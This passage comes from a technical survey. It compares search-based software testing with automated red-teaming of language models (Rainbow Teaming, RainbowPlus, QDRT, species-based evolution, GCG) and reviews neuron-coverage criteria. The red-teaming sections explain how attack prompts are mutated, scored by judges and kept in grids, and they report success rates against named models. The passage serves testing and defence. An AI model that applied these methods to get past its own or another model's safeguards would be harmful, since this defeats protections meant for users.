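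McMinn also explains that simple hill climbing can get stuck. It moves to a better neighbour until there is none, so it can stop at a local peak or on a plateau, where every neighbour scores the same. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate, with probability e^(−δ/t), where δ is the drop in score and t is a "temperature" that falls during the run. A candidate that scores 1 lower is accepted 61% of the time when t is 2, but less than 1% of the time when t is 0.2.

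A small change in the code can create a plateau. If the programmer writes `ok = (x == 4242)` and later tests `if (ok)`, the distance at that condition is the same for every wrong value of `x`, so it no longer guides the search. One remedy is to build a better fitness function from the code itself. *Symbolic Search-Based Testing*, by Baars, Harman and colleagues, does this by combining symbolic information with observations of the running program.

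### Keeping the best test for each branch

Real programs have thousands of branches, and pursuing them one at a time works badly. In *Whole Test Suite Generation*, Fraser and Arcuri (2011) explain that coverage goals depend on one another and that the search for any particular goal may fail. A tool could spend much of its time on a branch that no input can reach. Their tool EvoSuite, which generates unit tests for Java classes (*EvoSuite*, 2011), therefore initially evolved whole test suites towards all the goals together.

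Later versions went back to evolving single tests but scored each test on every branch. MOSA, an algorithm by Annibale Panichella and colleagues, gives each test a separate fitness value for each branch (*Testing with Fewer Resources*, 2019). For each uncovered branch, the test that came closest to covering it always survives into the next generation, even if it does badly on everything else (*Adversarial Specification Mining*, 2021). Once a test covers a branch, the algorithm archives the test and drops that branch from its goals. Only a shorter test that covers the same branch can then replace the archived one.

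EvoSuite's current algorithm, DynaMOSA, also orders its goals. According to *PROGRESS* (2026), it activates a branch's fitness function only after a test has covered the branch's parent. In the example above, it would ignore `x == 4242` until a test made `y` positive. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) cites results in which DynaMOSA covered at least as many branches as its two predecessors, in less time.

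### What could replace branch distance

No formula like |x − 4242| measures how close a reply is to being harmful. Red-teaming tools instead get their scores from a judge, the target model's own probabilities or a trained reward model, and each of these can fail in its own way.

A judge's graded score is informative if the target's replies vary along the scale. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) scored refusals 0, ambiguous replies 0.4 and compliant ones 0.8 or more. On GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, some kinds of attack scored 0 and others 0.8, so the score could guide the search. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all six kinds peaked at 0.4 and further generations made no difference, which is the same plateau that a boolean condition such as `if (ok)` creates in software testing. All three models are now outdated.

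A score of 0.4 means only that the reply was neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, so that result doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was halfway to failure. The plateau may also be partly due to the judge, which only checked for refusal phrases. Mitra reviewed 50 replies by hand and found that the judge had misclassified about 12%. A finer-grained judge might have given the ambiguous replies different scores, which could have guided a search.

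Scores can also plateau at the top of their scale. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, note that once a prompt has the maximum score on a fixed scale, the judge cannot identify a better one. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, do not compare tools by their highest score, because it is close to 1 as soon as one attack succeeds.

Partial credit can also mislead. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, use a moderation tool's score for illicit content and multiply it by 0.85 if the reply matches a refusal pattern. Suppose a refusal discusses the forbidden subject at enough length to score 0.8. After the penalty it still gets 0.68, which beats a reply that really complies but scores only 0.6. A search that follows this number may move towards wordier refusals. (How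 far searches exploit their judges is a question for the section on test oracles.)

The closest match to branch distance is the probability that the target model assigns to a chosen reply, such as an opening phrase that signals agreement. Suppose one prompt gives this phrase a probability of one in a billion and another gives it one in a million. The tester would almost certainly see only refusals from both, and a judge would score both at zero. But the second prompt makes the phrase a thousand times more likely, so it is closer to succeeding. GCG, an attack method from 2023, increases this probability using the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals, and Mitra notes that the prompts GCG produces are gibberish. The probability is also misleading when a model opens with the chosen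 phrase and then refuses, or complies without using the phrase.

A learned reward comes from a model trained on labelled examples. It usually gives a smooth number, so it is informative for replies that resemble its training data and less reliable for replies that don't. Tools often use it to train an attacker model by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues write the usual objective as the expected value of

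r(x, y) − λ × D(attacker, reference)

where r is the reward for prompt x and reply y, D measures how far the attacker has drifted from an ordinary language model, and λ sets the size of that penalty. The penalty helps to keep prompts fluent, but nothing in the formula rewards the attacker for producing prompts that differ from each other.

### Why one score gives one attack

This kind of objective tends to produce repetitive attackers, like the one Perez and colleagues trained. Selection alone is enough to cause this repetition. In the original genetic algorithm, which McMinn describes, a candidate's expected number of offspring is proportional to its fitness. Suppose a population starts with ten families of attack in equal numbers, and one family scores 0.9 while the others score 0.6. If offspring inherit their parents' scores, the best family's share grows from 10% to 46% after five generations,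 87% after ten and 99.7% after twenty.

The nine lost families also made the model misbehave to some degree, and each might have needed its own fix. A developer who receives a thousand variants of the winner learns about only one weakness. Raising the mutation rate or adding a bonus for variety helps somewhat, but *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) reports that search algorithms with such additions still tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions.

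EvoSuite mostly avoids the problem because a covered branch stops being a goal. A second test for the same branch counts only if it is shorter, so the search has to target other branches. Red-teaming needs some list of separate goals to use in place of branches.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites algorithm lets the user choose a few dimensions along which solutions should vary. The user supplies a performance measure f(x) and a feature function b(x), which describes a solution along those dimensions. For robot designs, f could be speed, and b could give height and weight. The user then divides each dimension into intervals to form a grid, and the algorithm looks for the best solution in each cell. It might return the fastest tall, heavy robot, the fastest tall, light robot, and so on.

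The algorithm begins by generating random solutions and placing each in the cell that matches its features. Then, until the budget runs out, it repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of the solution there (or crosses it with another), and measures the new solution's performance and features. If the cell matching those features is empty, the algorithm stores the new solution there. If the cell is occupied, it keeps only the better of the two solutions.

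Solutions compete only within a cell, so a slow robot can survive if it is the only one of its shape, much as AFL can keep an input that causes no crash. For the same reason, a very successful family cannot displace solutions with different features.

Searching all the cells together also works better than searching each one separately, because the best way to find a good tall robot may be to modify a short one. Mouret and Clune call this "goal switching" and cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Mouret (2018) suggests that this happens because the best solutions for different cells tend to have a lot in common and to lie in one part of the search space.

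A cell may stay empty because no solution with those features exists or because the search failed to find one, and the grid alone does not show which.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues, at Meta and two British universities, brought MAP-Elites to red-teaming. Their grid has ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. A language model writes the first prompts from the risk categories alone, with no outside dataset. Each iteration then runs like this:

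1. The program picks a parent prompt from the grid at random.
2. It picks a different cell as the destination, with a preference for cells whose prompts have low scores from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier.
3. A mutator model rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new attack style.
4. If the result shares too much wording with its parent, the program discards it. This removes about 24% of the rewrites.
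5. The target model replies to the new prompt.
6. A judge model compares this reply with the reply to the prompt already in the destination cell. It does so several times, with the order swapped, and the prompt whose reply is more unsafe by majority vote keeps the cell.

Pairwise comparison can still identify the worse of two replies when both would score the maximum of 1. Step 2 differs from MAP-Elites, which measures a solution's features after creating it. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before the mutator produces a rewrite. This avoids classifier errors, but a rewrite that misses its intended category still goes into that cell.

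After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe replies from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. On Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, the figure was 98%. These percentages cover only the 100 prompts left in the grid, not all the prompts tried. Each cell gets about 20 attempts. If attempts were independent and a cell never replaced a success with a failure, a 12% chance of success per attempt would be enough to fill 92% of the cells.

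Two ablations tested whether the prompts in the grid help produce better ones. In "No Stepping Stones", the program ignored the grid and wrote every new prompt from scratch. In "Same Cell Mutations", it rewrote each prompt only for the cell that prompt was already in, which amounts to 100 separate searches. Both did worse than the full method on Llama 2-chat 7B. When Samvelyan and colleagues used the method to find trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, removing the stepping stones reduced the average fitness from 0.91 to 0.79 and the share of filled cells from 97% to 90%. So goal switching seems to work for prompts as well as for robots, which is another reason to keep prompts that have not succeeded yet in GPTFUZZER's pool.

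But if a prompt for one cell needs only a small change to work in another, the two cells may contain the same attack. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the wording filter in step 4, success rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts shared much more wording, with self-BLEU up from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had filled the grid by copying its best prompts from cell to cell. The filter makes this less likely, but it compares a new prompt only with its parent, so two children of one parent can still resemble each other.

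Rainbow Teaming also did well on a fixed list of requests, the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench. It produced successful prompts for 41 of them, as classified by Llama Guard, compared with 11 for PAIR, an earlier method in which an attacker model refines prompts for one request at a time. With JailbreakBench's own classifier, the counts were only 7 for Rainbow Teaming and 1 for PAIR, so the ranking is more certain than the counts.

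Samvelyan and colleagues then trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse prompts from 12 finished grids. On prompts from three other grids, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, the rate still reached 39%. A test set drawn from earlier runs would have missed almost all of the remaining failures. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that the method has helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

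The grid has a lot in common with DynaMOSA's archive of one test per branch, but several differences matter.

| | DynaMOSA | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goals come from | The branches in the program's code | Categories that the researchers chose |
| How a goal counts as met | The branch ran | A judge or classifier calls the reply unsafe |
| Where near misses go | Into the population, if they are the closest to some branch | Into the grid, until a worse reply displaces them |
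| What one test can achieve | It can cover many branches at once | It competes for one cell |
| What happens after success | The search drops the goal and accepts only shorter tests | The search visits the cell less often but keeps trying to make the reply worse |

The most important difference is probably where the goals come from. A program's branches exist whether or not the tester thought of them, but the grid contains only the attack styles that someone thought to include, so nothing directs the search towards the others. A later section discusses whether a filled grid counts as coverage in the software sense.

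### More prompts per cell

Rainbow Teaming discards any prompt that loses a comparison with another prompt, even if it elicits an unsafe reply. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt with a fitness above 0.6, where fitness is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is unsafe. *Search-based Hyperparameter Tuning for Python Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes a similar software testing method called MIO, which stores a population of tests for each goal.

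After 1,000 iterations against Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus had collected an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with Rainbow Teaming's 100. To compare the tools on equal terms, Dang and colleagues also took only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. With one set of starting prompts, 95.6% of RainbowPlus's prompts succeeded, compared with 54.4% of Rainbow Teaming's. But RainbowPlus generates 20 candidates per iteration, while Rainbow Teaming's published loop generates one, so the two tools may not have made the same number of attempts.

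Although there are a hundred times as many prompts, they still fall into the attack categories the researchers wrote down. On three of the four models, the best prompts from the two tools were about equally diverse in wording.

In these experiments, Rainbow Teaming succeeded with 36–47% of its prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and 3–14% on Gemma 2 9B, far below the 92% that Samvelyan and colleagues reported for their Llama models. Dang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter mutator and a 1-billion-parameter judge, whereas the original study used 70-billion-parameter models for both. The targets differed too, but the strength of the mutator and judge may well matter as much as the search algorithm.

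On HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, RainbowPlus had an average success rate of 81.1% across twelve models, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of nine earlier methods. It averaged 93.8% on the ten open models, most of them from 2023, but only 29.0% on GPT-4o Mini and 6.0% on GPT-4.1 Nano. AutoDAN-Turbo reached 20.5% on GPT-4.1 Nano.

### Training attackers to fill the grid

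Wang and colleagues' method, QDRT, trains four attacker models to cover a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. The program assigns each attacker some of the styles and tells it which cell to aim for. The reward for a prompt x aimed at category c and style s is the average, over the target's replies y, of

P(c | x, y) × P(s | x) × r(x, y)

The reward is the product of three probabilities, namely that the reply falls in the right category, that the prompt has the right style, and that the reply is unsafe. Suppose an attacker is meant to use slang but falls back on a role-play prompt with an unsafe probability of 0.9 and a category probability of 0.8. If the style judge gives slang a probability of 0.1, the reward is only 0.07. A slang prompt with the same unsafe and category probabilities but a style probability of 0.9 would receive 0.65, so an attacker can no longer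 get a high reward by repeating one trick everywhere.

Wang and colleagues use classifiers to sort each tool's prompts into cells, which Rainbow Teaming does not do. Their QD-Score is the sum of the unsafe probabilities of the best prompt in each cell, with a maximum of 154. The table gives this score and, in brackets, the share of cells that contain a prompt. REINFORCE is ordinary reinforcement learning on a single reward. GFlowNets trains an attacker to produce prompts in proportion to their reward, so that it does not concentrate on the best ones.

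| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNets | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| QDRT | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

QDRT scores higher than GFlowNets almost entirely because it fills more cells. The prompt in a typical filled cell is about as effective for both methods. QDRT's average score per filled cell is 0.69 on Llama, 0.62 on Gemma and 0.86 on Qwen, against 0.70, 0.67 and 0.82 for GFlowNets.

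The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is less fair, because Wang and colleagues started Rainbow Teaming from raw benchmark prompts, while the trained attackers learned from prompts that PAIR had already improved. QDRT also trains on the same judges that score it. When a different model relabelled the attack styles, QDRT's QD-Scores fell by between 2% and 10%, but it kept its lead over REINFORCE and GFlowNets.

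A grid can also be too fine for the search. Mitra's grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six text encodings and six ranges of prompt length. The search filled only 36 of them (17%), and the number stopped growing after about 20 of the 30 generations. Each prompt comes from fixed templates around one standard request, and these must largely determine its length, so many of the empty cells may be impossible to fill. Mitra does not distinguish impossible cells from those the search missed.

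### Searching without a grid

Shelar and Desell replace the grid with "species", which are clusters of similar prompts, and their program usually chooses parents from within a species. Because the clusters form from the prompts themselves, the tester doesn't have to list attack styles in advance, but does have to define similarity. They tried two definitions. One compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The other uses a model that estimates whether each prompt logically implies the other.

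They combined each definition with two clustering methods. Leader-follower clustering groups prompts around the best prompt in each species. Incremental DBSCAN links neighbours into chains, so if prompt A is close to B and B is close to C, all three can join one species even when A and C are quite different.

Shelar and Desell ran each configuration ten times against Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 evaluations per run. They averaged the fitness of the best 50 prompts in each run and report the median of those averages across runs. The median was 0.80 for DBSCAN with either definition of similarity, 0.69 and 0.63 for leader-follower, and 0.60 for a search with no species. The runs varied so much that the confidence intervals for DBSCAN's advantage over leader-follower include zero. In every configuration, the best prompts became more alike in meaning as the search went on.

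The two DBSCAN configurations tied at 0.80 but had very different populations. With embeddings, a typical run ended with 55 species, and the 21 species whose best prompts scored above 0.9 had 20 different topic labels. With logical implication, chains of loosely related prompts merged nearly everything into one species. Among the prompts that scored above 0.9, 70 belonged to no species. These 70 covered seven topics, and 34 of them were linked to a single seed.

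## Coverage measured inside the model

Grids and species sort prompts by features visible from outside the model. Coverage in software testing instead records which parts of the program ran, and several groups have tried to measure something similar inside neural networks. Most of this work is on image classifiers, where the results are discouraging. The few experiments on language models have had slightly better results.

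### How well code coverage predicts bugs

A test cannot reveal a bug in code it never runs, so testers measure code coverage to find what their tests have missed. If no test has run an error-handling routine, for example, the next one can target it. Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run, and decision coverage is the share of branches they take. Multiple condition coverage is stricter, because it requires a test for every combination of condition values in a decision. A decision with n yes-or-no conditions therefore requires 2ⁿ tests, so `if (a && b && c)` needs eight.

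But a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random subsets of the developer-written tests for five large Java programs, a thousand at a time, in sizes of 3, 10, 30 and so on. For each subset, they measured coverage and the share of planted faults that it detected. Among subsets of the same size, the correlation between the two was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding neglected code but is a bad target.

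Holmes later co-wrote a paper that disputes this method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). It argues that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed, because random subsets of equal size are an unrealistic comparison. Testers usually raise coverage by adding tests, and large suites with low coverage rarely occur in practice. The paper also reviews a study of 250 Java projects in which statement coverage correlated strongly with the detection of planted faults.

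A fuzzer that covers more code tends to find more bugs, but coverage is a less reliable guide to which fuzzer is better at finding them. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 C programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each fuzzer and program. The correlation between branches covered and bugs found averaged 0.91, but the correlation between fuzzer rankings on the two measures was only 0.50. Where two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the measures usually disagreed about which was better on 10–20% of programs.

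These results are compatible because the figure of 0.91 uses measurements from throughout the runs. Both counts can only rise with time, so a fuzzer will have more of each after 20 hours than after one. That is not much help in choosing between two fuzzers that have each run for 20 hours. Small gains in coverage can also matter a lot. Böhme and colleagues cite an experiment with random testing in which more than half the bugs appeared in the last two-thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

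### From lines of code to neurons

Code coverage is of little use on a neural network, which runs nearly the same code for every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code in most of the networks they tested, so coverage could not guide a search for further inputs.

The same input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, so Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit that computes a number from the outputs of the previous layer and passes it on. Neuron coverage is defined for a set of test inputs and a threshold t:

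neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

Suppose a network has four neurons, with outputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and t is 0.5.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Input B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Input A covers neuron 1, or 25% of the network. Adding input B also covers neuron 2, which raises coverage to 50%. If the tester had set t to 0.25, neuron 3 would also count and coverage would be 75%. Branch coverage in a program needs no such threshold, because each branch either ran or did not.

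DeepXplore uses gradients to alter images and other inputs so that they increase neuron coverage (the share of neurons activated) and make several similar networks disagree. When the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One network for self-driving cars correctly turned left on one image, but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Because DeepXplore also optimizes for disagreement directly, it is hard to tell how much neuron coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues say that high neuron coverage alone may not induce many errors.

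They illustrate the idea with a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. Few pictures strongly activate both, so ordinary testing would probably miss a mistake that the network makes only on red noses, such as a clown's.

Neuron coverage would not reward the picture of the clown either. An ordinary face has already covered the nose neuron and a red car has covered the other, so a picture that activates both adds no coverage. AFL reduces a similar problem by counting edges instead of blocks, but counting combinations of neurons soon becomes impractical because a layer of 4,096 neurons contains more than 11 billion groups of three.

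### More detailed criteria

Later criteria record more than whether a neuron passed a threshold. The table lists those that matter for the experiments below.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) | Divides each neuron's range on the training data into k sections and counts the sections that tests reach |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | Counts how often tests push neurons above or below their training range for the first time |
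| Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) | The same, but only above the range |
| Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) | Counts neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one input |
| Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) | Counts distinct combinations of those most active neurons |
| TensorFuzz coverage (TFC) | Groups similar patterns of activity across a layer and counts the groups |
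| Neural coverage (NLC) | Measures how much neurons' outputs vary, separately and together |

K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) is similar to AFL's hit-count buckets. TensorFuzz, a fuzzer for neural networks, instead treats a layer's outputs as the coordinates of a point, and counts an input as new coverage if its point is further than a chosen distance from every stored point. With a distance of 10, an input 3 away from its nearest neighbour is redundant and one 12 away is new. This rule can count an unusual combination of familiar activations as new, because the combination may still be far from every earlier point. The tester has to choose the distance, and nearly every input will look new if it is too small or redundant if it is too large.

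### Raising coverage on purpose

If neuron coverage measures how thorough a test suite is, raising it should expose more failures. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested that prediction. Li and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that structural coverage of neural networks could be misleading.

They began with two standard attacks that make small changes to an image until a network misclassifies it. They added a second goal to each, spreading activity more evenly across the neurons of a layer. Giving this goal more weight generally raised neuron coverage. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, using eight networks that recognised digits, classified small photographs or steered a car.

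With eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, there were 64 correlations to examine for each supposed benefit of coverage.

| Supposed benefit of higher neuron coverage | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| More images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| More natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| A more even spread of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

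Both strong correlations in the first row came from one digit classifier under one attack. A similar classifier with half as many hidden layers had weak negative correlations at the same thresholds.

As the weight on the second goal rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. A search that pursues two goals will usually do worse on the first, whatever the second is, so this drop alone is not strong evidence against neuron coverage. Most of the correlations between neuron coverage and attack success were also weak. The results show that neuron coverage has no dependable relationship with failures, but not that it hides them. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, though they do not call it useless.

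The loss of naturalness is a separate problem, since an image or prompt may activate rare neurons simply because it is garbled.

### What a coverage criterion has to satisfy

Some defenders of the approach reply that the early criteria measured the wrong thing. NLC, a criterion published in 2023, instead describes how the outputs of a whole layer vary, because its designers argue that thresholds discard information and that neurons work together. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of that neuron's output across the test suite. For a layer, it is the average absolute value of the entries in the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of neurons varies together. The final score is the sum over all layers. In its designers' experiments on networks other than transformers, NLC did better than earlier criteria.

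Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that NLC is not a coverage criterion at all. They argue that a criterion needs three properties:

- Adding a test never lowers coverage.
- The order of the tests makes no difference.
- Coverage has a known maximum, so a tester can tell how much remains.

Ordinary neuron coverage has all three, but NLC has none of them once its designers' proposed correction is included. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from one neuron, the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, so measured coverage falls by more than a third even though the larger suite contains both original tests.

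NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that does not raise the score. That stops the score from falling but makes it depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the tool discards +5 and −5. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 once +10 and −10 are added. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times to measure this effect. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the lowest score was between 7% and 10% below the highest, depending on the network. They also found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total score.

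With a distance rule like TensorFuzz's, the number of points stored can also depend on the order in which inputs arrive. Suppose three inputs land at 0, 6 and 12 on a line, and the tool stores an input only if it is more than 10 away from every stored point. If they arrive in that order, the tool stores 0, rejects 6 and stores 12. If 6 arrives first, the tool stores only 6, because the other two are too close to it.

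Kim and colleagues also distinguish coverage from the ability to reveal faults, because a suite made up entirely of strange cases might find many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. The weak correlations that Harel-Canada and colleagues found therefore count less against neuron coverage if the tester wants a broad check of the network. They still matter for red-teaming, where testers guide a search by coverage to find more failures.

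### Attack queries and unusual text

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, applied five of these criteria to four language models, ranging from OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, to Gemma-2-27B-it, with 27 billion. They measured the coverage of 1,500 ordinary queries, then added 500 more queries of a single kind and measured it again. The table gives the average relative increase in neuron coverage. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately.

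| 500 queries added | Attention layers | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of the ordinary queries | 3.16% | 0.93% |
| Plain harmful requests | 6.23% | 2.40% |
| Jailbreak attacks | 15.23% | 2.96% |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, the attacks raised coverage of the attention layers from 51% to about 61%. The number of queries does not explain the increase, because replacing 500 ordinary queries with attacks also raised coverage, by about 11% on average.

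Zhou and colleagues take these results as evidence that neuron coverage is sensitive to faults, but they could equally be evidence that it is sensitive to unusual text. The attacks place harmful requests inside jailbreak templates, so they differ from ordinary questions in subject, wording and format. The comparison would be better if it also included 500 harmless queries in equally strange templates.

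Some of the results suggest that unusual text explains much of the increase in coverage. Plain harmful requests, which the safety-trained models should refuse, already raised attention-layer coverage twice as much as paraphrases did. The largest increase from attacks, 24%, was on Pythia-12B, which had no safety training and so no trained refusal for an attack to bypass. Zhou and colleagues mention unusual templates as a possible reason for the increase on such models. They measured coverage at the last token of the query, before the model began its reply. A model's activity at that point may already reflect how it will respond, but the measurement does not depend on whether the attack worked.

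A smaller experiment, however, suggests that strange text may not fully explain why attacks stand out inside the model. Zhou and colleagues grouped 800 queries by the activity they caused in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Early in the model, plain harmful requests and attacks fell into the same group, even though the attacks ended in extra text produced by GCG. Near the output, the two had separated, while ordinary queries and their paraphrases stayed together throughout. If strange text were the only cause, the attacks would probably have separated from the plain harmful requests early in the model too.

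The model's internal activity seems to contain information about how it will respond. Zhou and colleagues used this activity to build a detector that distinguished attacks from normal queries with an average accuracy of 93.61%. But a good detector is not necessarily a good coverage criterion, because a detector only has to separate two known kinds of input, while a criterion should help a tester find behaviour that no input has exercised yet.

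The other criteria also had problems. TKNP rose by 33% whether Zhou and colleagues added paraphrases or attacks. Nearly every query produced its own pattern in the attention layers, so adding 500 queries to 1,500 raised the count by a third regardless of their content. TensorFuzz coverage rose by 24% for paraphrases and 46% for attacks, but on the largest model the figures were 31% and 32%. Zhou and colleagues also had to adjust the settings for each model, with the threshold for neuron coverage ranging from 0.1 to 50 and the distance for TensorFuzz coverage from 5 to 1,000.

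### Comparing errors with noise

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of control that the jailbreak experiment lacked, although on different tasks. For their classification experiments, they took 5,000 texts that a language model classified correctly. They made a noisy version of each, with small edits that left the model's answer unchanged, and an erroneous version, with similar edits that made the answer wrong. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in one question had no effect, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the model say that two different questions meant the same thing.

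If a criterion responds to errors, the erroneous texts should add more coverage than the noisy ones. They added only slightly more. Ren and colleagues mostly give the difference as 0.32%, and once as 0.28%, but the 33 comparisons in their results table (11 settings on each of three types of transformer) average about 0.23 percentage points. In the same table, noisy texts added 95% as much coverage as erroneous ones, so almost all of the increase came from running new text through the model, whether or not the model got it wrong.

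About half of the 33 differences were statistically significant, so errors probably have some effect on coverage. The clearest case was ordinary neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 on decoder-only models, the type used for most chatbots. Erroneous texts raised coverage by 4.1 percentage points and noisy texts by 1.9. The newest model in the experiment was from the Llama 2 generation, so the effect would be worth testing on a current chatbot.

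High coverage also did not mean that testing was complete. On BERT, a Google model from 2018, the original 5,000 texts reached 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25. The model had classified all of them correctly, so a tester who stopped at full coverage would have found no failures. NLC could instead fall as texts were added, much as in the example with +10 and −10. On Llama 2, adding erroneous texts lowered it from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177.

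Neuron coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared their original suite of texts with suites of slight variations on a small sample of those texts. They expected the original suite to have the highest coverage, and a larger suite of variations to have more than a smaller one. The coverage criteria gave this order in 44 of 56 cases. In a second test, adding texts from a new category nearly always raised coverage more than adding the same number from an existing category.

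Kim and colleagues criticise the first of these designs, which Ren and colleagues adapted from the work on NLC. A network may process two inputs quite differently even if they look almost identical to a person, so a suite of near-copies is not necessarily less diverse. In one of their checks, 40 well-chosen images represented the variety of a 10,000-image test set. The objection is reasonable, but most testers would still want to know if their prompts were all variations on the same few. Neuron coverage can help with that, as can comparing the prompts' wording, for example with self-BLEU, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

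### Using coverage to guide the search

Ren and colleagues also tested using coverage as AFL does, to decide which inputs to keep. Their fuzzer started with 1,000 texts and altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. It saved failures separately and returned other texts to the queue if they raised coverage. The researchers generated 10,000 texts with each method.

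| Guidance | Failures among 10,000 generated texts |
|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| NBC | 1,815 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

With all three criteria, the failure rate rose by 4.56 percentage points, a 29% increase in failures. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, but these counts support the larger figure.) Neuron coverage alone found only 15 more failures than random mutation, which could easily be due to chance.

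This is the best evidence that activity inside a language model can guide a search, but coverage may not be the reason the guided methods did better. The random method appears to have altered only the original texts, while the guided methods also altered texts they had already changed. Repeated edits take a text further from the original, which makes a different answer more likely with or without coverage. This could also explain why three criteria did better than one, since a text had more ways to enter the queue. Ruling this out would require another baseline that returns the same number of altered texts to the queue but chooses them at random.

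Repeated edits might also change a text's meaning, in which case a new answer may be correct. The same drift affects prompt rewriting, and here it would inflate the guided methods' counts more than the random method's.

Computing coverage also takes time. At its observed failure rate, random mutation would need about 12,900 texts to find 2,045 failures, so guidance by all three criteria saves time only if computing coverage for 10,000 texts is faster than generating and testing another 2,900. Ren and colleagues report that computing coverage took about 265 seconds on classification tasks and about 7,700 seconds, or more than two hours, on translation and summarisation, where the models write longer outputs. The guided search also lowered the quality of those longer outputs more than random mutation did. BLEU, a score based on overlap with a reference text, fell by 10.65% with guidance and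 7.11% with random mutation.

These failures were wrong labels and worse translations or summaries, mostly from small models, rather than harmful replies from a chatbot, so the 29% gain may not carry over to red-teaming.

### Counting learned features

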